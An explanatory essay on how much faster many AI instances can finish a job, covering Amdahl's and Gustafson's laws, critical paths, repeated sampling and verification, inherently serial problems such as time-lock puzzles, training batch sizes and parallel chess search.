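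In reciprocal work, copies can save the time people spend explaining their methods to one another. If the wing and engine instances both know the two weight formulas, either can calculate the final weights alone. But if a test shows that the engines need an extra tonne of cooling equipment, the wing instance needs to know, and its redesigned wing will require further changes to the engines. Using copies therefore reduces the effort of mutual adjustment least on projects where the workers still have most to discover. That effort could even increase, since a million instances that each make discoveries will have far more to report than a team of ten.

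## How much faster can many workers finish a fixed job?

Even if AI instances could coordinate effortlessly, most jobs would include some work they couldn't share out. Amdahl used this point in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967) to argue against building computers out of many processors. About 40% of the instructions computers ran managed data, and this work seemed to have to happen in order. Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. This work would therefore limit a machine to five to seven times its original speed, however many processors it had.

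### Amdahl's law

Amdahl gave no formula, but his argument leads directly to one. Suppose a job takes one worker one unit of time, and a share s of it, the *serial fraction*, can't be split. If N workers divide the rest equally, they need s + (1 − s)/N in total, so

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

| Workers | Speedup, s = 10% | Speedup, s = 1% | Speedup, s = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
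| 100 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 91.0 | 500.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 99.99 | 999.0 |

If the serial fraction s is 1%, the first 99 workers make the job 50 times as fast, and the next 999,901 only double that speed. For a million workers to achieve even a 500,000-fold speedup, the serial fraction would have to be about one in a million, which is less than an hour of a job that would take one instance a century. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) found that small teams of AI agents generally stayed within Amdahl's limit.

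### Jobs made of many linked tasks

Amdahl's law assumes that only one worker can do one part of a job and that the rest divides perfectly. Many projects don't fit this assumption. Suppose a project has 1,000 stages, each consisting of 1,000 one-day tasks that can all be done at once, and no stage can start until the previous one is complete. One worker would need a million days, and any number of workers would need at least 1,000 days, so the speedup can't exceed 1,000. Amdahl's law would allow a million workers a speedup of a million, because more than one worker can always be busy and the serial fraction therefore seems to be zero.

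For a project like this, the critical path is a better guide than the serial fraction. If W is the work and C the length of the critical path, N workers need at least W/N and at least C. Princeton's *parallel schedules*, a set of course notes, also gives an upper limit:

time with N workers ≤ W/N + C

This holds as long as no worker is idle while a task is ready to start. Lecture slides from MIT give a short proof. All N workers can be busy on at most W/N days, because that is enough to finish all the work. On any other day, some workers are idle, so every ready task already has a worker and the longest remaining chain gets a day shorter. That can happen on at most C days.

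For the ten-day job with a four-day critical path and three instances, the upper limit is about 7.3 days. The job took five days when the surveys had to wait for the draft design. W/N + C is never more than twice the larger of W/N and C, so a team that keeps everyone busy takes at most twice as long as it would with the best schedule. This assumes that any worker can do any task, which is roughly true of copies of one AI model, and that handing tasks over takes no time.

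The limit applies to one way of doing the job. Another method might have a shorter critical path, although for some problems there are good reasons to think that no method has a much shorter one.

### Larger jobs in the same time

In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), Gustafson reported results that seemed to contradict the law. His group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physical simulations, with serial fractions of 0.4% to 0.8%, on a machine with 1,024 processors. Amdahl's law gives speedups of about 110 to 200 for those fractions, but Gustafson reported 1,016 to 1,021.

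The difference is that Gustafson had made the simulations larger to suit the machine. He argued that people with more computing power usually take on a bigger problem and keep the running time about the same. If serial work takes up a share s′ of the time on the parallel machine, then

scaled speedup = s′ + (1 − s′)N

With s′ = 1% and a million workers, this is about 990,000, compared with just under 100 from Amdahl's law.

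The two laws agree when the serial fraction is defined the same way in both. Amdahl's s is the serial share of the time one worker would take, while Gustafson's s′ is the serial share of the time the whole group takes. A single processor would spend far longer on the parallel part of the enlarged simulation, so serial work that took 0.4% of the time on Gustafson's machine would take only about 0.0004% on that processor. Putting that number into Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1,020.

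Amdahl's law is the right one for estimating how soon a particular job will be finished, such as when a hospital needs to know whether one drug is safe. If a company has a week to screen as many compounds as possible, Gustafson's law is the right one, because the question is how much a group can do by a certain date.

Gustafson's view that hardly anyone outside academic research runs a problem of fixed size on different numbers of processors may be true of simulations, but many other jobs have a fixed size. Someone who needs a proof of one theorem doesn't benefit from proofs of a thousand others. Even when a larger job is useful, its value may grow much more slowly than its size. For example, the best of a million compounds might be only slightly better than the best of ten thousand.

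His law also requires the serial part to stay about the same as the job grows, which he found to be roughly true of his simulations. In many simulations, though, a finer grid also needs shorter time steps, so the computer has to calculate more steps one after another and the critical path grows too.

### When extra workers slow the job down

Under both laws, adding workers never does any harm. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, describes a formula that allows for harm, called the *universal scalability law*:

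output relative to one worker = N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

σ measures the time workers lose queuing for something they share, and κ measures the time they lose keeping consistent with one another. If κ is zero, the formula is Amdahl's law with σ as the serial fraction.

Gunther explains σ with a factory in which machines break down and wait for a single repairman. A human who reviews the work of AI instances could be in the same position. Suppose each instance works alone for 99 minutes and then needs one minute of the reviewer's time, which makes σ 0.01. The reviewer can approve one piece of work a minute, so total output can't exceed 100 times that of one instance, however many instances are added. If 100 instances all ask for review at once, each cycle takes 199 minutes and their output is only about 50 times that of one instance, as Amdahl's law predicts. If they spread their requests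 evenly, their output could reach 100 times that of one instance.

The κ term grows with the number of pairs of workers, and Gunther compares it to Brooks's law. The 1,000-hour job in which every pair of workers had to talk for six minutes fits his formula with σ = 0 and κ = 0.0001. With those values, the job finishes soonest with 100 workers.

Output peaks at √((1 − σ)/κ) workers. The table uses σ = 0.01 and sets κ to either zero or one in a million.

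| Workers | Output with κ = 0 | Output with κ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 50.0 |
| 995 | 91.0 | 83.4 |
| 10,000 | 99.0 | 49.8 |
| 100,000 | 99.9 | 9.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99 | 0.99 |

With the tiny κ in the last column, output peaks near 995 workers, and a million workers get slightly less done than one.

These values of σ and κ are illustrative, not measured from AI instances, and the result depends heavily on them. If κ were a hundred times smaller, output would peak at about 9,950 workers, who would produce 98 times as much as one worker. If it were a hundred times larger, output would peak at about 99 workers, who would produce 34 times as much. Measuring a small team might not distinguish these cases, because the κ term hardly matters at ten workers.

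The formula also assumes that the effort of keeping work consistent grows with the number of possible pairs of workers. In a nearly decomposable project, most pairs have little to keep consistent, so output could start to fall much later or not at all. A developer who noticed output falling could also turn some instances off.

### Repeating the job instead of dividing it

When a job can't be divided, a developer can still have many instances attempt all of it. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.001 and the attempts are independent, a thousand attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A 99% chance takes about 4,600 attempts.

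The time saved is limited, though, by the length of a single attempt. If an attempt takes a day, a thousand instances that keep retrying need about 1.6 days on average. A million need one day, so they are only about 1.6 times as fast.

Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012), in *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, worked out the limit on speedup for computer searches whose running time depends on luck. Suppose each search takes a minimum of x hours plus a random, exponentially distributed time averaging m hours. If n independent searches run at once, the first finishes after an average of x + m/n hours, so the speedup can't exceed 1 + m/x. For example, if an instance needs an hour to read the background material and then an average of ten hours to find a solution, the limit is 11. Without a minimum time, the speedup would be n. Truchet and colleagues tested their approach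 on three standard puzzles using up to 256 processor cores. Its predictions were very close up to 100 cores and within about 20% after that.

The 63% figure can be far too high when 0.001 is only an average over many problems, because copies of a model fail on the same problems. If the model has a 1% chance on one problem in ten and no chance on the others, even a million attempts at each problem will solve only 10% of them. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that such variation always lowers the chance of success below what the simple formula gives.

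Even when a model has some chance of solving every problem, the hardest ones can make progress very slow. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the failure rate on any one problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the failure rate across a set with many very hard problems falls only as a power law. Under a power law, each halving of the failure rate might take four times as many attempts as the last.

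One way to pick the correct answer is to take the one that instances give most often. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 mathematics problems. At least one attempt was correct on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct on only 45%, a figure that hardly changed after about 64 attempts. When a model tends to give the same wrong answer to a problem, more attempts make that answer more likely to win the vote. Newer models would surely score higher on these problems, but voting can fail in the same way on problems that are hard for them.

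Automatic checks can do better than voting, but only if they rarely accept wrong answers. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is correct, and a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. Only about 9% of the accepted answers will be correct. More attempts will produce more accepted answers, but the correct share will stay the same. To raise that share to 90%, the checker would have to accept no more than about one wrong answer in 9,000.

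Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this problem in programming tasks. They had models write code until it passed basic tests, then ran much more thorough tests on the code that passed. Weaker models wrote more code that passed the basic tests but failed the thorough ones. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When they penalized wrong code, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Mathematical proofs in a formal language are much better suited to repeated attempts, because a computer can check each one without accepting a false proof.

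### More instances or faster ones

Running each instance faster also shortens the thinking on the critical path, so 100 instances at 2.5 times normal speed would finish a job with s = 1% about 126 times as fast as one instance at normal speed. A million instances at normal speed would finish it just under 100 times as fast.

Some developers sell faster output at a higher price. Anthropic's *Fast mode*, for example, runs the same Claude model with up to 2.5 times the usual output speed. Whether the extra speed is worth the price depends on how many instances are already working. With s = 1%, doubling a team from ten to 20 instances raises the speedup from 9.2 to 16.8, while doubling the speed of the original ten raises it to 18.3. At that size, adding normal instances makes sense if faster ones cost much more for the same amount of work. But doubling a team of 1,000 raises the speedup only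 from 91 to 95, while doubling its speed raises it to 182.

There is a limit to how fast one instance can run. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each depends on the ones before it. A developer can split the calculation for a token among several chips, but the chips have to combine their results repeatedly before the token is complete. In a simplified version of the model in Erdil (2025), *Inference economics of language models*, the time per token with G chips is

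a(√G − 1) + b/G

where b is the time one chip needs to read the whole model from its memory and a depends on delays in the network between chips. More chips reduce the second term but increase the first, so beyond some number they make the instance slower, whatever the developer is willing to spend.

Using a fuller version, Erdil estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, can write at most about 122 tokens per second on Nvidia's H100 chips, and that reaching this speed takes 48 of them. Better chips have raised such limits slowly. For a smaller Llama model, he estimates a maximum of 105 tokens per second on the V100 and 152 on the H100, which came two generations later.

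Software can help more. In *speculative decoding*, a small, fast model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks all the guesses at once, which turns some serial work into parallel work. Erdil estimates this roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at a given cost per token. A more capable model could also shorten the critical path by taking fewer steps to reach the same conclusion, even if it wrote no faster.

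None of these methods shortens the time spent waiting for outside events, such as experiments. Suppose half of the 1% serial part is thinking and the other half is waiting for an experiment. A million instances at 2.5 times normal speed would finish the job about 143 times as fast as one normal instance, compared with 250 times if the serial part were all thinking. Even if the instances could think instantly, the wait would limit the speedup to 200 times.

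## Are some problems serial by nature?

A task may have a long critical path only because nobody has found a better method. One worker needs 1,023 additions in a row to add up 1,024 numbers. But if 512 workers each add one pair, 256 workers then add those results in pairs, and so on, the total is ready after ten rounds. Whether every problem has a shortcut like this is a question in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and hardware problems require.

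### NC, P and the hardest problems to divide

Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995), in *Limits to Parallel Computation*, set out the main definitions. Let n be the size of a problem's input. The problem is in the class *P* if one processor can solve it in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. It is in the class *NC* if many processors can solve it in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of log n, and the number of processors grows no faster than a fixed power of n. (NC stands for "Nick's class", after the computer scientist Nick Pippenger.)

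Sorting and adding numbers are both in NC. With n² processors, a machine can compare every pair of items at once and then count, for each item, how many others are smaller. That sorts a million items in about 20 rounds but needs a trillion processors, so the theory's standard for a feasible number of processors is generous.

Every problem in NC is also in P. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in P have no such fast parallel solution. Nobody has proved this, so no particular problem in P is known to be outside NC.

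The best candidates are the *P-complete* problems. One is to work out the output of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, given its inputs. A single processor can go through the gates in order. If the circuit is a long chain in which each gate needs the result of the one before, extra processors don't seem to help. Computers consist of such gates, so a fast parallel conversion can turn any problem in P into a question about a circuit. A fast parallel method for evaluating circuits would therefore lead to a fast parallel method for every problem in P.

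Researchers have failed for decades to find that method, which is part of the evidence that NC and P differ. The best general techniques for speeding up an arbitrary sequential program also achieve little, and they need enormous numbers of processors. One of them cuts T steps to roughly √T. It would reduce a million steps to about a thousand, but would need more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ processors to do so.

Even if NC and P differ, a P-complete problem can still benefit greatly from parallel work. Suppose a circuit has a trillion gates, arranged in a million levels of a million gates each. Evaluating circuits of this square shape is P-complete, yet a million workers could evaluate one level at a time and finish a million times as fast as one worker. P-completeness is evidence only against the extreme speedups that define NC. Greenlaw and colleagues point out that for n below about ten trillion, a method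 taking √n steps is probably better in practice than one taking (log n)⁴ steps.

### A puzzle that resists parallel work

A *time-lock puzzle* is a calculation that should take a certain amount of time however many computers work on it. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner designed one in 1996. The puzzle's creator multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n, then publishes n and a number of steps, t. The solver starts with 2, squares it, divides by n and keeps the remainder, then does the same to that remainder, and so on for t squarings in all. If n is 77, the sequence begins 2, 4, 16, 25, because 16² is 256, which leaves 25 when divided by 77. With such a small n the sequence soon repeats, but real puzzles use numbers hundreds of digits long.

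*Time-Lock Puzzle with Examinable Evidence of Unlocking Time* (Mao, 2000) explains that repeated squaring seems to be the only known method for anyone who doesn't know the primes. The puzzle's creator knows them and can use a shortcut. Since 77 is 7 × 11, the remainders of the powers of 2 after division by 77 repeat every 6 × 10 = 60 powers, so the creator can replace a huge exponent with its remainder after division by 60. In a real puzzle, this reduces trillions of squarings to a few thousand at most. A solver could search for the primes instead, and many computers can share that search, but no known method would finish it in a reasonable time for numbers as large as those in real puzzles.

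In 1999, Rivest made a puzzle of this kind for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. It required about 80 trillion squarings, and he meant it to take 35 years. In his talk *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest explained that he had assumed 3,000 squarings a second at the start. At that speed the puzzle would have taken about 845 years, but he expected computers to become 22% faster each year until 2012 and 7.5% faster each year after that.

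Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the LCS35 puzzle on 15 April 2019 with an ordinary Intel Core i7-6700 processor. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) gives his computing time as three years and three months, while MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* gives it as three and a half years. A team called Cryptophage finished on 10 May after two months, using an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for a particular task. Fabrot's processor averaged roughly 780,000 squarings a second, and Cryptophage's FPGA averaged roughly 15 million.

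Neither solver of Rivest's original puzzle skipped any squarings. Rivest said that the 80 trillion squarings still had to be done, but that each one had become much faster than he predicted. Multiplying two long numbers divides well, because a chip can multiply many pairs of digits at once, so special hardware can speed up each squaring even though the squarings must be done in order. Predicting how long a serial job will take therefore requires forecasting how fast each step will become, and Rivest's forecast was off by 15 years. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* gives an expected time of at least 15 years for his replacement puzzle, although Rivest said he had aimed for 50.

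### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Cryptographers had to design the time-lock puzzle to be serial. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that many problems people want AI to solve are serial too. They call a problem *parallel* if it is in NC (which they call TC) and *inherently serial* if it is not. Their hypothesis is that progress on many important problems requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computing. The four kinds of problem they name as inherently serial are predicting cellular automata, predicting the motion of many interacting bodies, making sequences of decisions, and answering mathematical questions.

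The case is strongest for the first two. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change according to a fixed rule about their neighbours, and researchers have shown that predicting some automata is P-complete. Moving bodies such as colliding billiard balls can be arranged to carry out any computation a computer can. Predicting such systems in general is therefore at least as hard to divide as evaluating circuits. Both conclusions depend on NC and P being different.

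Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about decision-making in an environment they constructed. An agent sees two circuits and must choose one, then pick gates from it. Its reward is the depth of the deepest gate it picked, provided that every gate it picked outputs 1. To choose well, the agent needs to know roughly how deep the deepest gate that outputs 1 is in each circuit, and even estimating this is P-complete. If NC and P differ, any fast parallel decision rule will therefore earn an arbitrarily small fraction of the best reward in some of these environments.

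If NC and P differ, the theorem proves that some decision problems are serial, but not that ordinary ones are. Liu and colleagues only conjecture that serial decision problems are common. They also mention getting around the theorem by finding a good decision rule through a long serial learning process and then compressing it into one that runs quickly.

Their case about mathematics rests on a resemblance between school word problems and arithmetic circuits. Both are networks of arithmetic steps in which later steps use earlier results, and evaluating arithmetic circuits is P-complete in general. But Greenlaw and colleagues report that evaluating them is in NC if the circuit's *degree* stays within certain limits. Each given number has degree one, multiplying two results adds their degrees, and adding two results keeps the larger degree.

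Suppose a word problem has 20 steps, each of which multiplies the last result by a new given number. As a polynomial in the given numbers, the answer has degree only 21, and workers can multiply the 21 numbers in pairs and finish in five rounds. If each step squared the last result instead, the degree would double each time and pass a million by step 20. Time-lock puzzles use repeated squaring, but school problems rarely do. Their resemblance to time-lock puzzles is therefore weak evidence that school problems are serial.

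Liu and colleagues also cite experiments by Aggarwal and Welleck on four mathematics benchmarks, in which one long chain of reasoning gave better results than a vote among several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. This shows that longer reasoning helps current models, but voting is a poor test of parallel work. The instances neither divide the problem nor check each other's answers, and a mistake that many of them make can easily win the vote, as Bay and Yearick found.

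The paper's other theorem is about diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it over many successive steps, often to produce an image. If the neural network that performs each step can only solve problems that a fixed-depth circuit can solve, the same limit applies to the whole model, even with infinitely many steps. This is because a well-trained model gets close to its final distribution of outputs quickly, so a fixed number of steps is enough to favour the right answer, and the remaining steps only refine the output. The theorem doesn't cover badly trained models, or outputs that become more complex as the problem grows.

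A language model gains serial computation by writing out its reasoning, but many human jobs may be more like the diffusion model, with a long sequence of steps that are not all necessary.

### Learning in a few rounds

So far the workers have started with all the information they needed. Often, though, workers have to get information by trying things, and each trial takes time. Then how much they can achieve depends partly on the number of *rounds* of trials, because they choose all the trials in a round before they see any of its results.

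In a *bandit problem*, a decision-maker repeatedly chooses between options whose average rewards are unknown. Suppose hospitals will give each of a million patients one of two drugs and want as few avoidable failures as possible. In the *batched* version, they can change the treatment plan only a few times.

After m patients have tried each drug, chance differences in the results are about 1/√m, so the hospitals could miss a real difference of about that size. With two rounds, they test the drugs on about m patients and then give everyone else the drug that did better. The test may cause up to m avoidable failures, and missing a real difference may cause up to about 1,000,000/√m. The best compromise is m = 10,000, where each of these limits is about 10,000. Another round lets the hospitals start with a smaller test and run a larger one only if the first is inconclusive. With k rounds, the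 worst-case number of avoidable failures is roughly T raised to the power 1/(2 − 2¹⁻ᵏ), where T is the number of patients.

| Rounds | Avoidable failures among a million patients, worst case |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250 |
| One per patient | 1,000 |

These figures leave out constant factors, but they show that extra rounds soon add little benefit, with five rounds doing nearly as well as a million.

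Other problems need many rounds, however many trials fit into each. Suppose a team is looking for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface and can measure the height and slope at any points. If the surface has sharp creases, this is *non-smooth convex optimisation*. With one coordinate, a thousand measurements in a single round will find the lowest point to within about a thousandth of the range. With a hundred coordinates, trying ten values of each would take 10¹⁰⁰ measurements, so the team has to use the slopes from each round to decide where to measure in the next.

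An opponent who designs the surface can make these slopes reveal very little. The surface's height at each point is that of the highest of N tilted planes, each sloping in a random direction. Small offsets rank the planes so that plane 1 is the highest at practically any point the team might choose in the first round, and the team learns only that plane's slope. Once the team knows plane 1, it can find points where plane 2 is the highest, and so on. In a space with enough dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any guess made without knowing it, so a million guesses in one round reveal no more than one guess.

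On a region of radius one, the lowest point is about 1/√N below the centre, and the team can't get near it until it has found all N planes. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 100 rounds, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 10,000, provided there are enough dimensions.

Neither result depends on whether NC equals P, because the workers lack information that unlimited computing power between rounds would not supply. But both results describe worst cases, and an opponent designed the creased surface to be unhelpful.

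### How large a batch can a neural network use?

Training a neural network is a similar search. Developers adjust the network's weights to reduce its *loss*, a measure of its errors, using a *batch* of examples to estimate the slope for each adjustment. Many chips can split the work on a batch, but each adjustment has to wait for the previous one.

A small batch gives a noisy estimate, and a larger one gives a better estimate that allows bigger steps. Eventually the estimate is so good that enlarging the batch further hardly helps. McCandlish and colleagues introduced the term *critical batch size* for roughly this point in 2018, as *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) recounts. In a common simplified model,

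number of updates = S(1 + B*/B)

where B is the batch size, B* is the critical batch size and S is the number of updates that would be needed even with an unlimited batch. Doubling a tiny batch almost halves the number of updates. At the critical size, training takes 2S updates, so no further increase can make it more than twice as fast.

The critical batch size grows with the amount of training text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted to experiments: the critical batch is 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. For a billion training tokens, this gives a batch of about 390,000 tokens and 2,600 updates. For 100 billion, it gives a batch of about 3.4 million tokens and 29,500 updates. A hundred times as much text therefore allows a batch about nine times as large, but requires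 about 11 times as many updates in sequence. Because the serial part grows with the job, Gustafson's law doesn't hold here.

The formula doesn't fit every training method. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained a model on 10.4 billion tokens with batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The formula predicts a critical size of about 1.2 million, but even the largest batch raised the loss by no more than 0.004, while cutting the number of updates from about 40,000 to 5,000. The true limit for this method may be above 2 million.

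The critical batch size also changes during training. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured it on two open language models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, and found that it starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off. Starting with a small batch and enlarging it during training gave OLMo 1B a slightly better loss than the original run, with 43% fewer updates. Measurements from only the first part of training would have suggested that the work can hardly be divided.

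### From theory to strategy

Nobody has shown that strategic insight is P-complete. The claim would be hard even to state, because P-completeness applies to precisely defined questions with inputs of every size, and "find a plan that defeats this rival" is not such a question.

Even if some formal version of strategy were proved hard to parallelise, real cases might be easier than the worst case. *Linear programming*, which planners use to allocate limited resources, is P-complete in general, but it is in NC if each constraint involves at most two quantities. An approximate answer might also be enough. Reproducing the result of one standard method for packing items into containers is P-complete, yet a fast parallel method can get within any fixed percentage of the best packing. For some P-complete problems, however, even a very rough estimate is as hard to parallelise as an exact answer.

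A different method may also avoid the serial steps. Gaussian elimination, the usual way to solve a system of linear equations, is P-complete in a common version that reorders the equations as it goes, but another method solves the same equations in NC. Someone who knew only the usual method would think the problem itself was serial. Human strategists work out their plans in long chains of thought, but this may likewise be due more to their method than to the problem.

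None of this shows that strategic work can be divided. There is no proof that strategic insight is serial, but nobody has a parallel method for it either. Some planning problems are probably harder than anything in P, because the number of possible plans doubles with every yes-or-no choice. Even if a million instances divided such a search almost perfectly, they could search plans with only about 20 more choices than one instance could in the same time.

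The results about rounds may be more relevant to a real contest, where much of the information comes from acting and seeing what happens. If a developer wants to know which of two approaches works better, a few large rounds of trials may be enough. If a rival controls what each trial reveals, the contest could be more like the creased surface, where the developer learns no more from a million simultaneous trials than from one.

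## How well does game-tree search run in parallel?

Chess and Go are contests in which researchers can measure how much extra workers help. Programs for these games choose moves by *search*, which means playing out possible continuations, judging the positions they reach and working backwards to the best first move. The continuations branch like a tree, and dividing the branches among workers is hard because what one worker finds often makes another's work unnecessary.

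### Why pruning makes the branches depend on each other

The basic method is *minimax*. The program looks a fixed number of moves ahead (a move here is one player's turn), scores the final positions and assumes that each player will choose the best move for themselves. Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has three replies to each. After A, the replies score 5, 7 and 6 for White. Black will choose the reply that scores 5, so A is worth 5. After B, the replies score 3, 8 and 9, so B is worth 3. White should therefore play A.

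*Alpha-beta pruning* gives the same answer with less work, but the saving depends on examining the best move first. If the program has already found that A is worth 5, and the first reply to B scores 3, then B can't be worth more than 3, so the program can skip the other two replies and score four positions instead of six. If it starts with B, it has to score all six, because every reply to A is better for White than 3.

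Now suppose two workers take A and B at the same time. The second worker scores all three replies to B, because A's value is not available until the first worker finishes. Together they take as long as scoring three positions, while a single worker would take as long as scoring four, so the speedup is 4/3 instead of 2.

Pruning saves far more in larger searches. If every position has W moves and the program looks D moves ahead, minimax scores Wᴰ final positions. Marsland and Campbell (1982), in *Parallel Search of Strongly Ordered Game Trees*, give the smallest number that alpha-beta can score, which requires it to try the best move first in every position. When D is even, this number is

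2W^(D/2) − 1

With 36 moves per position and a depth of six, alpha-beta with perfect move ordering scores 93,311 positions, compared with about 2.2 billion for minimax. Real programs can't order moves perfectly, but they come fairly close. In simulations with 24 moves per position and a depth of four, Marsland and Campbell found that alpha-beta scored about 2,900 positions when the first move was best 70% of the time. It would have scored 1,151 with perfect ordering and about 10,400 with random ordering, while minimax would have scored 331,776.

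This efficiency makes the search hard to share. Suppose 1,296 processors each take one combination of a first move and a reply (36 × 36) and share no results. Each then searches to depth four, scoring 2,591 positions if the moves are perfectly ordered. One processor working alone would score 93,311 positions, so the speedup is about 36, the square root of the number of processors. Together, the processors score about 36 times as many positions as one would alone.

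Finkel and Fishburn (1982), in *Parallelism in alpha-beta search*, predicted a speedup of at least this order, √k for k processors. They arranged the processors in a tree. Those at the top hand out positions and pass down better scores as they arrive, and those at the bottom run ordinary alpha-beta. The example above doesn't pass scores down and assumes perfect move ordering and branches of equal size.

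The square-root limit applies only to some ways of dividing the search. In *Improved Speedup Bounds for Parallel Alpha–Beta Search*, Finkel and Fishburn analysed another method, which starts with the lines that any search would have to examine and gives a greater speedup when the best moves come first. If the processors already had the best move in every position, they could score all 93,311 positions at once and confirm the result, so only finding good moves has to happen partly in sequence.

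Dividing something other than the moves doesn't help much. Gérard Baudet proposed splitting the range of possible scores, so that each processor checks whether the position's score falls in a different part of the range. According to Marsland and Campbell, this makes the search at most five or six times faster, however many processors there are, because even the processor with the right part of the range has to do the minimum search needed to establish the score.

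### Young Brothers Wait

In the late 1980s, Rainer Feldmann and colleagues in Germany published a rule for when to share work, described in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Young Brothers Wait Concept*. "Brothers" are the alternative moves in one position, and the method treats each position as follows.

1. A processor lists the moves and puts the most promising one first.
2. It completes the search of that move, the eldest brother, before anyone starts on the others.
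3. If the result shows that the opponent would never allow this position, the processor stops. Nobody has wasted time on the younger brothers.
4. Otherwise, the result sets a score to beat, and idle processors can search the remaining moves at the same time.
5. If one of them finds a move that rules the position out, the others drop their work and look for something else to do.

The same rule applies in every position further down the tree. It works well because in more than 90% of the positions that allow pruning, searching the first move is enough to show this, according to the chess programmer Robert Hyatt in a comment quoted on the Chess Programming Wiki. Hyatt also points out that processors lose time waiting for the first move in positions where every move needs a search anyway.

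When moves are perfectly ordered, the waiting slows the search little. With 36 moves per position and a depth of six, the rule leaves a critical path of 15 positions out of 93,311, so the speedup could reach about 6,200-fold if communication took no time. Searching two moves deeper multiplies the work by 36 but only about doubles the critical path. Larger searches should therefore divide better than small ones, as Gustafson found for physical simulations.

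Feldmann and Peter Mysliwietz used this method in their chess program Zugzwang. With 256 processors, it ran 126 times as fast as with one. An average search took five minutes and would have taken a single processor about ten and a half hours. The processors were busy about 83% of the time, so idleness explains only part of the shortfall from a 256-fold speedup. The rest presumably came from communication and from searching positions that a single processor would have skipped.

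A 1995 description in Game AI Forum's *Zugzwang* claims that the program calculates moves more than 400 times faster with about 1,000 processors, but gives no measurements. If the claim is right, the speedup per processor fell only from 49% to about 40% when the number of processors roughly quadrupled.

Speedups like these depend on the single-processor search used as the baseline. Feldmann's group had earlier reported a speedup of about 11 on 16 processors, and Jonathan Schaeffer objected that a parallel search looks better when the search on one processor is inefficient. A program that orders its moves badly can prune very little, so its branches hardly depend on each other and are easy to divide among processors. Such a program could have an excellent speedup and still choose its moves more slowly than a better program. The group agreed that a parallel search should be compared with the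 best program for a single processor. The same caution applies to any claim about a team of AI instances, since a team can look impressive next to a badly organised single instance.

### Sharing results instead of dividing the tree

Many chess programs now use a much looser method called *Lazy SMP* (symmetric multiprocessing, in which processor cores share one memory). Every *thread*, a separate stream of work on the machine, searches the whole tree from the current position instead of being assigned a part of it, and some threads look further ahead than others. The threads share a large table of positions already searched. When a thread reaches one of these positions, it can use the stored result, or at least try the stored best move first.

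The threads duplicate some work, but they never wait for one another. A thread that runs out of time before finishing a deeper search can still leave useful results for later, as a programmer explains in *Time to depth concerns*, a discussion on the forum TalkChess. The threads widen the search as well as deepen it, so the time taken to reach a given depth is a poor measure of their benefit. Developers measure playing strength instead, according to a comment in another TalkChess discussion, *SMP SF Formula*.

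Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, uses its own form of Lazy SMP and supports hundreds of threads. Its developers ran two matches of 1,000 games, in which the weaker side had one thread and one minute per game, plus 0.6 seconds a move. *SMP SF Formula* quotes the results, which predate Stockfish's use of a neural network to judge positions.

| Stronger side | Wins | Draws | Losses | Rating advantage |
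|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight threads, same time | 476 | 521 | 3 | 179 points |
| One thread, eight times the time | 561 | 434 | 5 | 218 points |

The developers described this as roughly 82% efficiency, because the 179 points gained with eight threads are 82% of the 218 gained with eight times the time. That percentage compares rating gains, not speed. Eight times the time is three doublings, so each doubling was worth about 73 points. At that rate, 179 points correspond to about 2.5 doublings, so using eight threads was worth about as much as giving one thread 5.5 times the time. The loss is smaller with two threads. A forum user calculated from a test in *Stockfish 8* that using two threads was worth about as much as giving one thread 1.91 times the time.

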